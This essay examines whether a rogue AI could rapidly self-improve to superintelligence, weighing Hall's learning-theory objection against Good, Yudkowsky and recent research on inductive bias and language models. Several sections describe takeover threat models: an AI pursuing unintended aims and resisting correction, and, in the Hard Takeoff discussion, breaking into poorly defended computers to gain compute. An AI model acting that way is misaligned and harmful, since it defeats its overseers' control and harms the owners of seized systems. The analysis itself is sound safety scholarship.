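# Could a rogue AI rapidly improve itself to superintelligence? What the nature of learning implies

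## What is the rogue self-improvement scenario, and what is the objection from learning?

The rogue self-improvement scenario is a hypothesis in which a single AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design. The improved system does the research better and improves the design again. Within months or less, it goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. By then it is pursuing aims its makers did not intend, and nobody can correct it.

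One objection to the scenario is that it rests on a poor understanding of how learning works. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall made this objection in "Learning and AGI", a post on the blog of the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit best known for promoting nanotechnology, and called the scenario a myth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can.) Hall expected real learning machines to be specialists for the near future, and only organisations of them to be fully general learners. The scenario combines several claims, and how much Hall's objection weakens it depends on exactly what they are.

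### From Good's argument to "foom"

Discussions of this scenario usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that the ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

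One round of self-improvement is hard to dispute. If people could build the machine, and it is better than people at design, then it should be able to design a machine better than itself. But an explosion needs many rounds, and Good gave no reason why each improvement should be as large as the one before, and no estimate of how long each would take. Good also assumed a machine that starts far above human level. The modern scenario starts with a system about as good as people at AI research, so its proponents have to explain how it would reach the level Good assumed.

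Good did not mean the idea of an explosion mainly as a warning. His 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and it goes on to describe the machine as the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile" enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already used the word "explosion" for the same process and said it might end in utopia or in human extinction, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

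They are separate in later versions too. The *Intelligence explosion* page on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, sets out the argument that the philosopher David Chalmers published in 2010. It has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be something more capable (AI+); and if there is AI+, there will soon be something far more capable still (AI++). Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. The premises don't require a single system to go through every stage, or the result to be hostile.

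In blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether generally intelligent AIs would improve their own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, but Hanson doubted it. Hanson used the word "foom" in the title of his 19 November post *AI Go Foom*, which summarised Yudkowsky's view. The collected edition, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, uses the word to mean this rapid self-improvement.

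Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, went beyond Good by offering a mechanism, which the essay compared to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a constant effort *m* produces improvement, then ability *y* grows in a straight line, *y = mt*. If the improvement feeds back into the effort, the rate of growth depends on the level already reached, *dy/dt = my*, and the solution is exponential, *y = e^(mt)*. Yudkowsky did not think the real curve would follow that equation, but made the rougher claim that a process that feeds on its own output will either peter out quickly or run away, and that keeping it at a pace people find comfortable would take an oddly exact law of diminishing returns. A commenter objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation does not distinguish fast growth from slow, and that seems right. The equation shows how feedback changes the shape of growth, but working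 out the speed requires measurement.

*Hard Takeoff* also describes how slow self-improvement might become fast. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. Yudkowsky argued that even if 10,000 times the computing power produced only a tenfold gain in speed, every later improvement would run on the larger base, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

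### Five claims in one story

Anyone who accepts the whole scenario accepts five claims:

1. A single system can be a general learner, where a learner is anything that improves at a task through data or experience, whether a program, a person or a group.
2. That system can improve its own ability to improve. When AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next, the process is recursive self-improvement. If the gains grow larger or come faster with each round, it is an intelligence explosion.
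3. The gains come fast. A fast takeoff, which Yudkowsky called a hard one, is a passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or less.
4. The system outpaces everyone else. In a unilateral takeoff, also called a local one, a single system or project gets ahead of the rest of the world combined.
5. The system acts against its makers. A rogue AI pursues aims that its developers and operators did not intend, and resists or evades correction.

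How fast a takeoff happens and whether it has a single winner are more separable than the story suggests. A dozen rival companies could all speed up together, which would be a fast takeoff with no single winner. A single project could also pull ahead without going especially fast. Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, noted that a processor of the time could perform about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century, a relatively narrow window, but added that a foom lasting two years would serve the argument just as well. In the comments, Hanson pointed out that if an AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but has been done before. By then the two sides were arguing about who would be ahead and who would know, and the speed of the process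 mattered only insofar as it affected those questions.

Fast progress could also happen without general learning. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, K. Eric Drexler argued that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion is to automate research and development, which does not require general-purpose agents. Narrower tools, each taking over part of the work of building AI, could together automate the full cycle of AI development. Someone who holds this view could reject the first claim on the list and still expect the third to come true.

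The claim that a rogue AI would have bad aims needs a separate argument. Yudkowsky argued that researchers with shallow insight would build a system that changes itself haphazardly, that its values would drift as it did so, and that those values would freeze once it could guarantee its own modifications. Whether or not he is right, his argument is about how people specify and preserve goals, so knowing how fast an AI's capability grows would not settle it.

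### Hall's objection, step by step

Hall's post is undated, but it discusses *Foundations for a New Science of Learning* by Meltzoff, Kuhl and colleagues (2009), then a recent paper in *Science*. According to a Salk Institute news release, *New science of learning offers preview of tomorrow* (2009), the paper appeared in the issue of 17 July 2009. So Hall cannot have written the post before that summer, and probably wrote it not long after. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as president of the Foresight Institute in 2009 and 2010.

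The post begins with Hall's idea of a universal learner, which he based on a result from computer science. Turing showed that a simple machine of the right kind can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time. Hall proposed a similar threshold for learning. A learner that crosses it could in theory learn anything that any other learner can, and so could keep improving itself without limit. For Hall, building AGI means getting a machine over that threshold. He added that universality ignores speed, so it has no practical use for judging real machines. But designers can use it to work out how much of a very capable AI they must build themselves and how much it could build on its own once running.

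Hall wrote that computational learning theory shows a strong inverse relationship between how fast a learner learns and the range of things it can learn. The reason is inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others. Strong assumptions let a learner settle on an answer after a few examples, but they also rule out many answers in advance, including some that may be true. According to Hall, each human has a more or less arbitrary balance between speed and range.

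Hall then predicted that the machines people build in the near future will be "limited individuals with carefully-tuned biases", made to learn particular kinds of things quickly and reliably, because "that's what people need and will pay for". The trade-off alone implies only that no machine can have both the greatest speed and the greatest range. The conclusion that machines will be narrow also depends on Hall's forecast about buyers, which could be wrong even if the learning theory is sound.

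If individuals are narrow learners, general learning has to come from somewhere else, and Hall argued that it comes from groups. His example of a universal learner was the scientific community, which outlives its members, can grow as knowledge grows, and contains people with many different biases, some of which are likely to suit any given problem. He also drew on the *Science* paper, in which Meltzoff and colleagues brought together findings on how children learn, and concluded that human learning is much more communal than individual. Babies, for instance, learn more from a person in front of them than from the same person on a large television screen, and they follow an adult's gaze to find out what is worth attending to. These findings support a claim about machines only indirectly, since a program does not need a parent's gaze to direct it to its data and can directly copy what another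 program has learned.

Readers looking for reassurance tend to overlook the last step of Hall's argument. Hall wrote that the ultimate general learners will be organisations of specialised machines. He expected people to graft these onto human organisations, ranging from markets through scientific bodies to governments, and the machine organisations to eventually replace the human ones. He dismissed as a myth the lone machine that raises itself to near-godlike power and takes over the world, but he still expected machines to end up running the institutions that people run now, through a more gradual and collective process.

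### What Hall did not deny

Hall had argued two years before the post that AI could improve itself without limit, although the post alone is easy to read as denying this. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines what some researchers call the bootstrap fallacy, the view that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a mistake. That view is based on decades of learning programs that stopped making progress. After weighing the arguments on each side, Hall rejected it and concluded that universality is possible, with the scientific community as at least one working example.

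In that paper, Hall presents the trade-off between speed and range as one of his opponents' arguments. They reason that every usable learner needs a strong bias, that a strong bias limits generality, and that universal learners are therefore impossible. Hall replied that an individual may well get stuck with the wrong bias, but a community can search through many biases until one fits. He also thought the average human mind might fall just short of universality, and wondered whether a speeded-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done while one at 140 or 200 would improve itself "in an exponential takeoff". He left that question open, but it fits poorly with the later post because it allows that a single sufficiently able mind might be enough.

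Hall argued against alarm because he expected delays. He estimated that in 2007 only the ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and the software did not exist. Turning a theory of mind into working programs would take years, and the first human-level systems would do jobs well short of research. His most important argument for the later post is that AIs must reach the level of research scientists, and form a community, before self-improvement can build on itself without limit. He therefore expected any takeoff to come more slowly than some writers had imagined. He was responding in particular to Nick Bostrom and Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) had introduced Good's argument to a new generation of readers.

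Hall puts no number on "more slowly", and other figures in the same paper suggest it need not mean slowly by human standards. Hall calculated that if computing kept getting cheaper at the rate of the time, then ten years after the first human-level AI the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person on hardware of the same cost. It could read a book in a second and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. At that rate, each member of a community of AI researchers would do a century of thinking in about five weeks. Experiments and manufacturing would not speed up to match, and the delay Hall predicts may depend more on them than on the need for a community.

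### Where the objection lands

Hall's post directly contradicts only one of the five claims, that a single system can be a general learner. Hall himself defended the claim that AI can improve its own ability to improve, though he thought a group would do it. The post offers no separate argument against rapid improvement. Hall's position implies that a fast takeoff must wait until there are enough research-level machines, but this doesn't establish how fast progress would be after that.

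Whether the objection rules out one project outpacing the world depends on who owns the organisation of learners. Hall seems to have pictured specialised machines spread through the economy, with so many builders and buyers that nobody gets far ahead. But the whole organisation could run inside one company's data centres. To outsiders it would then look much like the single runaway system Hall called a myth, even though it would meet his requirement for a community with a variety of biases.

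The objection doesn't address whether AI would act against its makers. Hall dismisses the lone rogue because he thinks it would be too limited to take over, and his post gives no reason to expect its aims to be good. So if the premise that individual AIs are narrow is wrong, the objection gives no other reason to think we would be safe from a hostile system. Hall did write about machine ethics elsewhere, in his book *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine*, a chapter of which grew into the 2007 paper.

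### How developers make a current model

Hall wrote before the methods behind today's AI existed, so his premises need testing against how current systems are built. A general-purpose model, one trained model that handles many kinds of task, starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text across a vast amount of writing and computer code, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The network learns grammar, chemistry and programming without being assigned them, because each helps with prediction. Developers then train the model further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and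 the algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human judges or another model. On a verifiable task, one whose result can be checked easily and reliably, such as code with tests or a formal proof, the score can come from the check itself. Finally, people use the model as an agent by running it in a program that repeatedly lets it read the situation, take an action such as running code or searching the web, and see the result. The weights normally stay fixed during use. An agent can keep notes and read them back, but a lasting change to the model takes another round of training. For these systems, recursive self-improvement therefore mostly means AI helping to build and train its successor, whereas Yudkowsky in 2008 described a program rewriting its own thinking.

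## Must a fast learner be a narrow one?

Hall's case for narrow machines starts from a trade-off between how fast a learner learns and how many different things it can learn. Learning theory supports part of this, and the argument is stronger than Hall's few lines about it in the blog post suggest.

In the version that Hall set out in 2007 on his opponents' behalf, a strong inductive bias narrows what a learner can find and makes it more likely to settle on an answer that beats its near neighbours but is far from the best. AI researchers had already met a similar problem in programs that search for solutions. "Strong" methods, with a lot built in, were brittle, while "weak" methods, with little built in, couldn't handle problems of any real size. In the Foresight Institute's *Learning and search*, a companion to the post on AGI, Hall added that a well-prepared search can probably invent one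 fairly sophisticated concept, but the next needs a new set-up. If people have to provide each set-up, much of the generality comes from them.

### Why assumptions save examples

A standard result from computational learning theory quantifies this. Suppose a learner has to find a rule that answers yes or no for any input. It starts with a finite list of candidate rules, H, one of which is correct. It sees *m* random examples with their correct answers, eliminates every rule that gets any of them wrong, and picks any one of the rules that remain.

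The risk is that a bad rule survives by luck. If a rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, it gets through one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and through *m* of them with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is itself less than e^(−ε*m*). The list has |H| rules, so the chance that any bad one survives is less than |H| × e^(−ε*m*). To push that chance down to δ, it is enough to have

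*m* = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples. The number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence is its sample complexity, and this formula is an upper bound on it.

A doctor asks each patient ten yes/no questions and wants a rule for predicting who has a certain disease. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers. The doctor wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that the rule's error is at most 10% (ε = 0.1). If the rule must be a simple "and" rule, such as "fever and cough and no rash", then each question must be answered yes, must be answered no, or doesn't matter. That makes about 3^10 = 59,049 rules, and about 140 patients are enough. If any rule is allowed, each of the 1,024 sets of answers can mean disease or no disease independently of the rest. That makes 2^1024 rules, and the formula gives about 7,128 patients, which is more than the number of possible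 sets of answers.

This last figure is an upper bound, so 7,128 examples are guaranteed to be enough, but a learner may need far fewer. One that saw each of the 1,024 inputs once could memorise all the answers. Even with random draws (and all inputs equally common), a learner that memorises what it has seen and guesses at random on the rest gets its average error down to 10% after about 1,650 examples. The figure of 140 is loose too. An "and" rule with four conditions is true of only one input in sixteen, so a learner that always answers "no" is already right about 94% of the time. The formula therefore shows that strong assumptions are sufficient for fast learning. Hall's argument also depends on their being necessary, and proving that takes a different theorem.

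### No free lunch

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) restates their conclusion that all learning algorithms perform equally well on unseen cases if you average over every possible problem and weight each equally.

A learner with no assumptions can remember examples but can't generalise from them, as the doctor's problem shows. Suppose the doctor has seen 1,000 of the 1,024 possible inputs. That leaves 24 unseen, so 2^24 rules, nearly 17 million, still fit everything seen so far. For any one of the unseen inputs, exactly half of those rules give yes. If all rules were equally likely at the start, the remaining ones are equally likely now, so the thousand examples carry no information about any unseen input.

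Wolpert shows how odd this is with an example. Researchers often use cross-validation, in which they test several algorithms on data held back from training and pick the one that does best. A colleague who picked the one that does worst would do just as well, averaged over all possible problems. No scientist would work that way, so all of them rely on some assumption about which problems the world contains, and according to Wolpert nobody has managed to state that assumption formally. An algorithm's expected performance is a sum over all problems of how well it does on each, weighted by how likely that problem is, so its success depends on how well it fits the world it learns in.

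So Hall was right that a fast learner needs a strong bias. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and argue that the bias should be narrow. They reason that a system with finite energy can give almost none to each task if it spreads it over infinitely many. They also point to negative transfer, in which a network performs worse because its tasks compete for its capacity. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, whose training and design were aimed at predicting protein structures and which made dramatic gains at that task. They expect an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse at each than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts inside.

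### Real problems are not an even sample

The weak point in using no free lunch this way is that it averages evenly over all possible problems, nearly all of which nobody will ever meet. Wolpert says plainly that the even distribution is a tool for proving theorems, and that the theorems give no reason to think it describes the world. Some people who argue for specialised AI accept this too. A comment under *Response to Blake Richards*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes the neuroscientist Blake Richards as granting that the set of all possible tasks includes "some really bizarre stuff" that no AI system needs to do.

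*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) made this objection precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so data with a pattern has low complexity. Very little data has low complexity. If you pick a string of bits at random, the chance that a program at least ten bits shorter can produce it is at most 1 in 512. Sampling all problems evenly therefore means sampling mostly noise, so it is unsurprising that learning fails.

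Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the correct answers in a range of real datasets, and in most of them the answers shrank to well below the size that random answers would need. They also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays and advertising clicks, into pictures and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks learned them well enough for the researchers to prove meaningful limits on their errors. The bias of an image network evidently suits much more than images. In another experiment, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave higher probability to number sequences that came from shorter formulas, and this effect was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained networks with random weights showed the same bias.

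Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* addresses the same question for optimisation, where the aim is to find the best input rather than to learn a rule. It shows that all methods tie on a set of equally likely problems exactly when shuffling which outputs go with which inputs, in any problem in the set, always gives a problem that is also in the set. Sets of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition. The doctor's "and" rules don't meet it, because shuffling the answers of the rule "everyone with a fever has it" gives a random list of 512 yeses and 512 noes, which will almost never be an "and" rule.

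Wolpert replies that showing real problems are unevenly distributed doesn't establish which algorithm suits them, and that attempts to refute no free lunch with algorithmic information theory simply assume that short programs are more likely. His logic is correct, so the case for broad learners has to be empirical. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues provide empirical evidence, because they measured how well particular networks fit particular data. But people tend to collect and publish datasets that they expect to contain a pattern, so the datasets probably make the world look slightly more patterned than it is.

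### A learner that rules nothing out

A bias can limit what a learner can learn, as Hall's trade-off assumes, or it can set the order in which the learner tries rules. Suppose the doctor tries the "and" rules first and turns to other rules only if no "and" rule fits the patients so far. If the true rule is an "and" rule, at least one "and" rule will always fit, so the doctor never tries the others and 140 patients are enough, as before. If the true rule is of another kind, the doctor will still find it eventually. This learner can learn everything the broad one can, and it learns simple rules as fast as the narrow one. It has to be slow on nearly everything else, because only a few rules can come early in the order.

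Goldblum and colleagues use a general version of this idea. In place of ln|H|, which charges the learner for every rule it considers, their bound charges only for the complexity of the rule it ends up with. If the shortest program for that rule is *K* bits long, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on *n* training examples by at most

√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

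For a rule of 1,000 bits, about 35,000 examples reduce this gap to ten percentage points at 95% confidence, no matter how many other rules the learner could have chosen.

Ray Solomonoff took the idea to its limit in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length *L* bits a weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. The method assumes only that some program generates the data or its probabilities. If that program is *L* bits long, the total penalty for not knowing it in advance is at most about *L* bits, however long the sequence runs. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, calls it the first sound and general theory of optimal prediction from experience, and a yardstick for every real predictor. Hall used it in 2007 as one argument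 that universal learning is possible, since it will find any regularity in any string of symbols.

No computer can run it, and Hall noted that this is true of any complete method. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can define a sequence in which each symbol is the one the predictor rates less likely. A program can produce this sequence, so a complete method would have to learn it, but the predictor gets it wrong for ever. Strictly, then, no program can be a universal learner in Hall's sense, and joining many programs into an organisation doesn't help, since the whole is still a program. I doubt that this matters much in practice, because the sequence that defeats a predictor depends on the predictor's own workings, and the predictor would rarely meet it. Hall concluded that nothing seems to prevent ever better approximations.

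Those approximations bring back something like the old trade-off, though. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so a learner that tried them all in order would run out of computing power long before it reached anything interesting. A learner that prefers simple explanations needs less data, but it still needs some idea of where to look for them.

### Where a bias can come from

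Hall imagined machines with "carefully-tuned biases", which suggests that an engineer tuned them. A learner can also acquire its bias from data. Suppose the doctor has worked on many related diseases and found that only the same two of the ten questions mattered each time. Two questions have four possible sets of answers, so there are only 2^4 = 16 possible rules for the next disease. The formula now gives 58 patients instead of 140, because the doctor has already learned from the earlier diseases which questions matter.

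Pretraining does this on an enormous scale. A language model reads trillions of words once, which is very slow learning by human standards, and its weights come to encode a great deal about how language, code and the things they describe tend to behave. The model can then often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is fast, and because the pretraining data covers so many subjects, it also works across a wide range of tasks, as measurements of current models confirm. The trade-off still applies to the new task, since the model needs a strong bias to learn it from so few examples. But the bias came from data, and a developer can copy it to any number of machines.

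Goldfeder and colleagues end up close to this position. They recommend self-supervised learning, the family of methods that includes pretraining, as a way to gain general knowledge that makes later specialisation quick. Their goal is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks that humans can't. They object to calling such a system general because it would still handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had criticised an earlier statement of this view for confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that brains could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention. They are right about that, but a rogue AI would only need to be good at AI research,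 engineering and dealing with people, not at solving every computable problem, and the system they propose would be good at all three.

A learned bias has limits, because the no-free-lunch argument also applies to the process that produces it. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Even if Smith's algorithms have usually beaten Jones's, we have no reason to expect them to win next time unless we assume something about how future problems resemble past ones. Similarly, a pretrained model learns a new task quickly only when the task has enough in common with what the model saw in training, and nobody has a good way to tell in advance whether it does. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still lists the inductive bias of the standard training method among the questions it wants researchers to work on.

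One hard case is extending a rule beyond the range of the examples, as when a child learns to count a few objects and then realises that the numbers go on. *Model Successor Functions* (2025) points out that training data is always finite, while the principle behind it may apply without limit. Researchers had studied this problem under several names, such as length extrapolation, without formally defining it, and the paper proposes a formal definition.

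Another limit is that what a model learns in one conversation doesn't accumulate the way a person's experience on a job does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI companies were spending so much to train particular skills into models beforehand if the models would soon be able to learn on the job. If they wouldn't, he argued, AGI was not imminent. The essay quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote that billions of dollars were going to experts who write questions and sample answers aimed at precisely the abilities that benchmarks test. Whatever this implies about timing, the observation about training has some force, because a model that gets its breadth from thousands of separately trained skills is less of a general learner than its range of abilities suggests.

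### Do language models approximate universal induction?

Some researchers think the bias language models acquire is close to the ideal one. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, come closer to Solomonoff induction than any other existing sequence predictor. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) offer a proof that a well-trained model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) approximate Solomonoff's. If they were right, one trained model would already be a rough universal learner, and Hall's prediction of narrow individuals would be doubtful.

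Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject this. In their view a language model compresses data statistically, by exploiting which symbols tend to follow which, and this is different from finding the program that produced the data. The digits of π show the difference. They look random to ordinary statistical tests, but a short program prints them. Training rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data, and the best possible score goes to a model that matches them exactly. Nothing in that objective lists programs or gives shorter ones more weight. (The same paper uses a related argument against the idea that models can improve by training on their own output.)

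This seems right to me as a point about the training objective, and it exposes a gap in Wan and Mei's proof. They use the language model to build a family of programs that encode a text, then add up the weights of those programs. The totals equal the model's next-token probabilities, up to a factor that is the same for every token. But the same calculation would recover a bad predictor's probabilities equally well. To reach Solomonoff's predictions, they also have to assume that their family of programs represents all programs well, which is most of what they needed to show. Zenil and colleagues make a similar criticism but treat the construction as compatible with their own view.

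However, as Zenil and colleagues accept, the objective doesn't settle what a trained network has learned. GPT-3's preference for sequences with short formulas wasn't part of its objective either. So they also tested 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models had only the digits in the prompt to go on, so this was also a test of in-context learning. The researchers listed 177,591 simple rules for producing sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, such as repeating a block or choosing each digit from the two before it. They used a mixture of these rules, weighted towards the shorter ones, as a small computable stand-in for Solomonoff induction. For comparison, they used the Krichevsky-Trofimov code, which only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this counter a tenth of its weight can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it, since log₂ 10 = 3.32.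 The researchers checked whether the language models also stayed within 3.32 bits of the counter.

No model stayed within 3.32 bits of the counter. On its worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. The 3.32-bit limit comes from the choice to give the counter a tenth of the weight. Solomonoff induction would instead weight the counter by the length of its shortest program. If that program took 40 bits, even this ideal predictor could fall 40 bits behind without breaking its guarantee.

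Whether the gap stops growing is a better question, and Zenil and colleagues looked at this too. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit levelled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits behind it, while three others kept falling further behind. This is real evidence against those last three, though 256 digits is a short run. The researchers also found that in 80 of 91 trials, the models' predictions didn't match any mixture of the listed rules. I would give that little weight, because any predictor that allows for rules outside the list, including Solomonoff's, must fail this check.

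The set-up was also unusual for a language model, which had to read bare digits with no explanation. The researchers discarded any probability it gave to anything else, which for one model was as much as 83%. When they put a space after each digit, some apparent effects of model size disappeared, and they report no established effect of size in either direction. They also exempt the strongest current systems, naming Fable and Astra, which they class as neurosymbolic because the systems combine a neural network with explicit programs. The paper's title therefore claims more than the experiment can support.

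I conclude that language models don't inherit Solomonoff's guarantee from the way developers train them, and that nobody has shown that they have it for some other reason. Young and Witbrock claim that transformers come closer to Solomonoff induction than the alternatives do, and a transformer losing to a simple counter on a worst-case sequence doesn't refute that. Whether language models have the guarantee matters less for Hall's argument than it first seems, because a learner can be very broad without being universal.

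A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on the trade-off. Zenil and colleagues showed several methods the first 16 bits of sequences from 48 hidden rules and asked them to predict the next 64. A small transformer, trained from scratch on just those 16 bits, got 54% right, barely better than guessing. A method with a list of 11,250 candidate rules, which gave equal weight to every rule that fitted, got 75%. Giving more weight to shorter rules lowered this to 65%. The researchers see this as support for searching through explicit rules. But the transformer had no pretraining, and the other methods had a list that contained the answer. I think the experiment mainly shows how much a suitable bias helps, and here a good list of candidates helped more than a general preference for simplicity.

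### How much of the trade-off survives

Hall's premise holds in a weaker form. No learner can learn everything quickly, and one that learns from a few examples must already assume a lot about the answer. With the same amount of data and computing power, a specialist may well beat a generalist at the specialist's own task, particularly when the generalist's tasks have little in common.

But a fast learner need not be narrow across the tasks people care about. Those tasks are a minute fraction of all possible tasks, and they share enough structure for one bias to help with a great many of them. A learner can also acquire that bias once, slowly, and then learn quickly as long as its tasks resemble what it has seen. Hall's argument is strongest for tasks without that resemblance. A system trying to improve itself might well face such tasks, since new research is by definition not in the training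 data. Learning theory can't determine how much a pretrained model's bias would help with them.

It also cannot show which machines people will choose to build. Hall's prediction that they will be narrow must therefore rest mainly on his other reason, that buyers want particular jobs done and will pay for machines that do them.

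## Has demand produced narrow systems or general ones?

As Hall forecast, companies buy AI for particular jobs, such as writing code or answering customers. But they buy the same general-purpose model for many of those jobs, so Hall was mostly wrong to expect that demand would produce narrow systems. Still, today's models are less general than the range of jobs they do suggests.

### The economic case for narrow software

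The economic case for narrow software was strong when Hall wrote, and Robin Hanson had made it a decade earlier. He posted *Is Software Generality Overrated?* (Hanson, 1997) to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, in May 1997, days after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue was another fairly specialised system that had passed a milestone on the way to AI. Hanson expected software as broad as a human mind to be possible one day, but wondered how long its costs would delay it. General software runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain, and somebody would have to write down the huge store of common sense that people rely on. The benefits looked modest, since many people spend their days on one narrow task and never use most of their own breadth. Hanson thought people might therefore keep the most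 general reasoning for themselves and leave routine work to computers, perhaps for so long that improved human brains would arrive before general AI.

The writer Damien Broderick (1997) replied the next day that writing common sense down might be the wrong approach. Cyc, a project that tried to do so, had reportedly taken a century of human labour without getting very far. But he added that each person needs between 7 and 35 years to pick up the unspoken knowledge that intelligence depends on, whereas a machine's knowledge, once compiled, could be copied any number of times. Hanson answered that uploads (human minds copied into computers) would have the same advantage, so it mattered whether anyone compiled common sense before uploads appeared. Language models have since settled this in Broderick's favour, because they learned a great deal of common sense in pretraining and their weights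 are very easy to copy.

Some people still argued for narrow systems after language models had become impressive. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay entered for a prize on the future of AI, predicts that the main obstacles to AGI will be overcome within five to ten years but that nobody will bother to build it. It argues that, given equal data and computing power, a thousand narrow networks would beat one general network at any real business or military objective, because the general one would take longer to train and check, answer more slowly and need thousands of times more computation.

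### Secretaries, truck drivers and programmers

In the 2007 paper, Hall made more specific predictions, which are easier to score. He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Automatic programming, in which a computer writes programs for itself, was a strong field until about 1980 but had nearly disappeared by 2007. Hall also saw a divide in the history of AI between programs that learned from experience, but only within an area fixed in advance, and programs with a general design that "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Anyone going by that record would have expected narrow machines.

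The jobs came in a different order. By late 2026 general-purpose models write most of the code at the leading AI companies but still have trouble with ordinary office work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel described a supply chain of firms that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, but at one point it forgot where certain credentials were stored, which a good secretary would remember. The systems that drive cars are mostly ones that companies built for driving, as Hall's picture of narrow machines would suggest.

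The mistake about programmers undermines one of Hall's reasons for expecting a slow takeoff, since programming is a large part of AI research.

A footnote in Hall's paper helps explain the mistake. It credits the computer scientist Lou Steinberg with observing that it takes arbitrary knowledge of the real world to understand a specification much simpler than the program it describes. Someone who asks for software to book meeting rooms won't mention that a meeting can't end before it starts, or that two groups can't share a room. So programming on request was never a narrow job, and a model trained on nearly everything people write was better prepared for it than a program given only knowledge of programming.

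### Why one model for many jobs paid

General models also made financial sense because a developer can spread the cost of one training run over many uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model costs $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each job, while a specialist costs $5 million per job. For *n* jobs the general model costs 1,000 + *n* million dollars and the specialists cost 5*n* million, so the general model is cheaper for more than 250 jobs. It can also take on jobs that nobody would build a specialist for. A task worth $2 million, for example, justifies $1 million of adaptation but not a $5 million specialist. The bet on a thousand narrow networks doesn't account for such jobs, since it assumes that somebody has already identified the thousand jobs and gathered the data for each.

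A specialist is cheaper to run, because a large general model does more computation for each answer. With the same figures, if the general model is already trained, a specialist costs an extra $4 million. If it saves a tenth of a cent per use, it pays for itself after four billion uses. Few jobs come near that number, but a code editor that offers each of a million programmers a thousand suggestions a day would reach it in four days.

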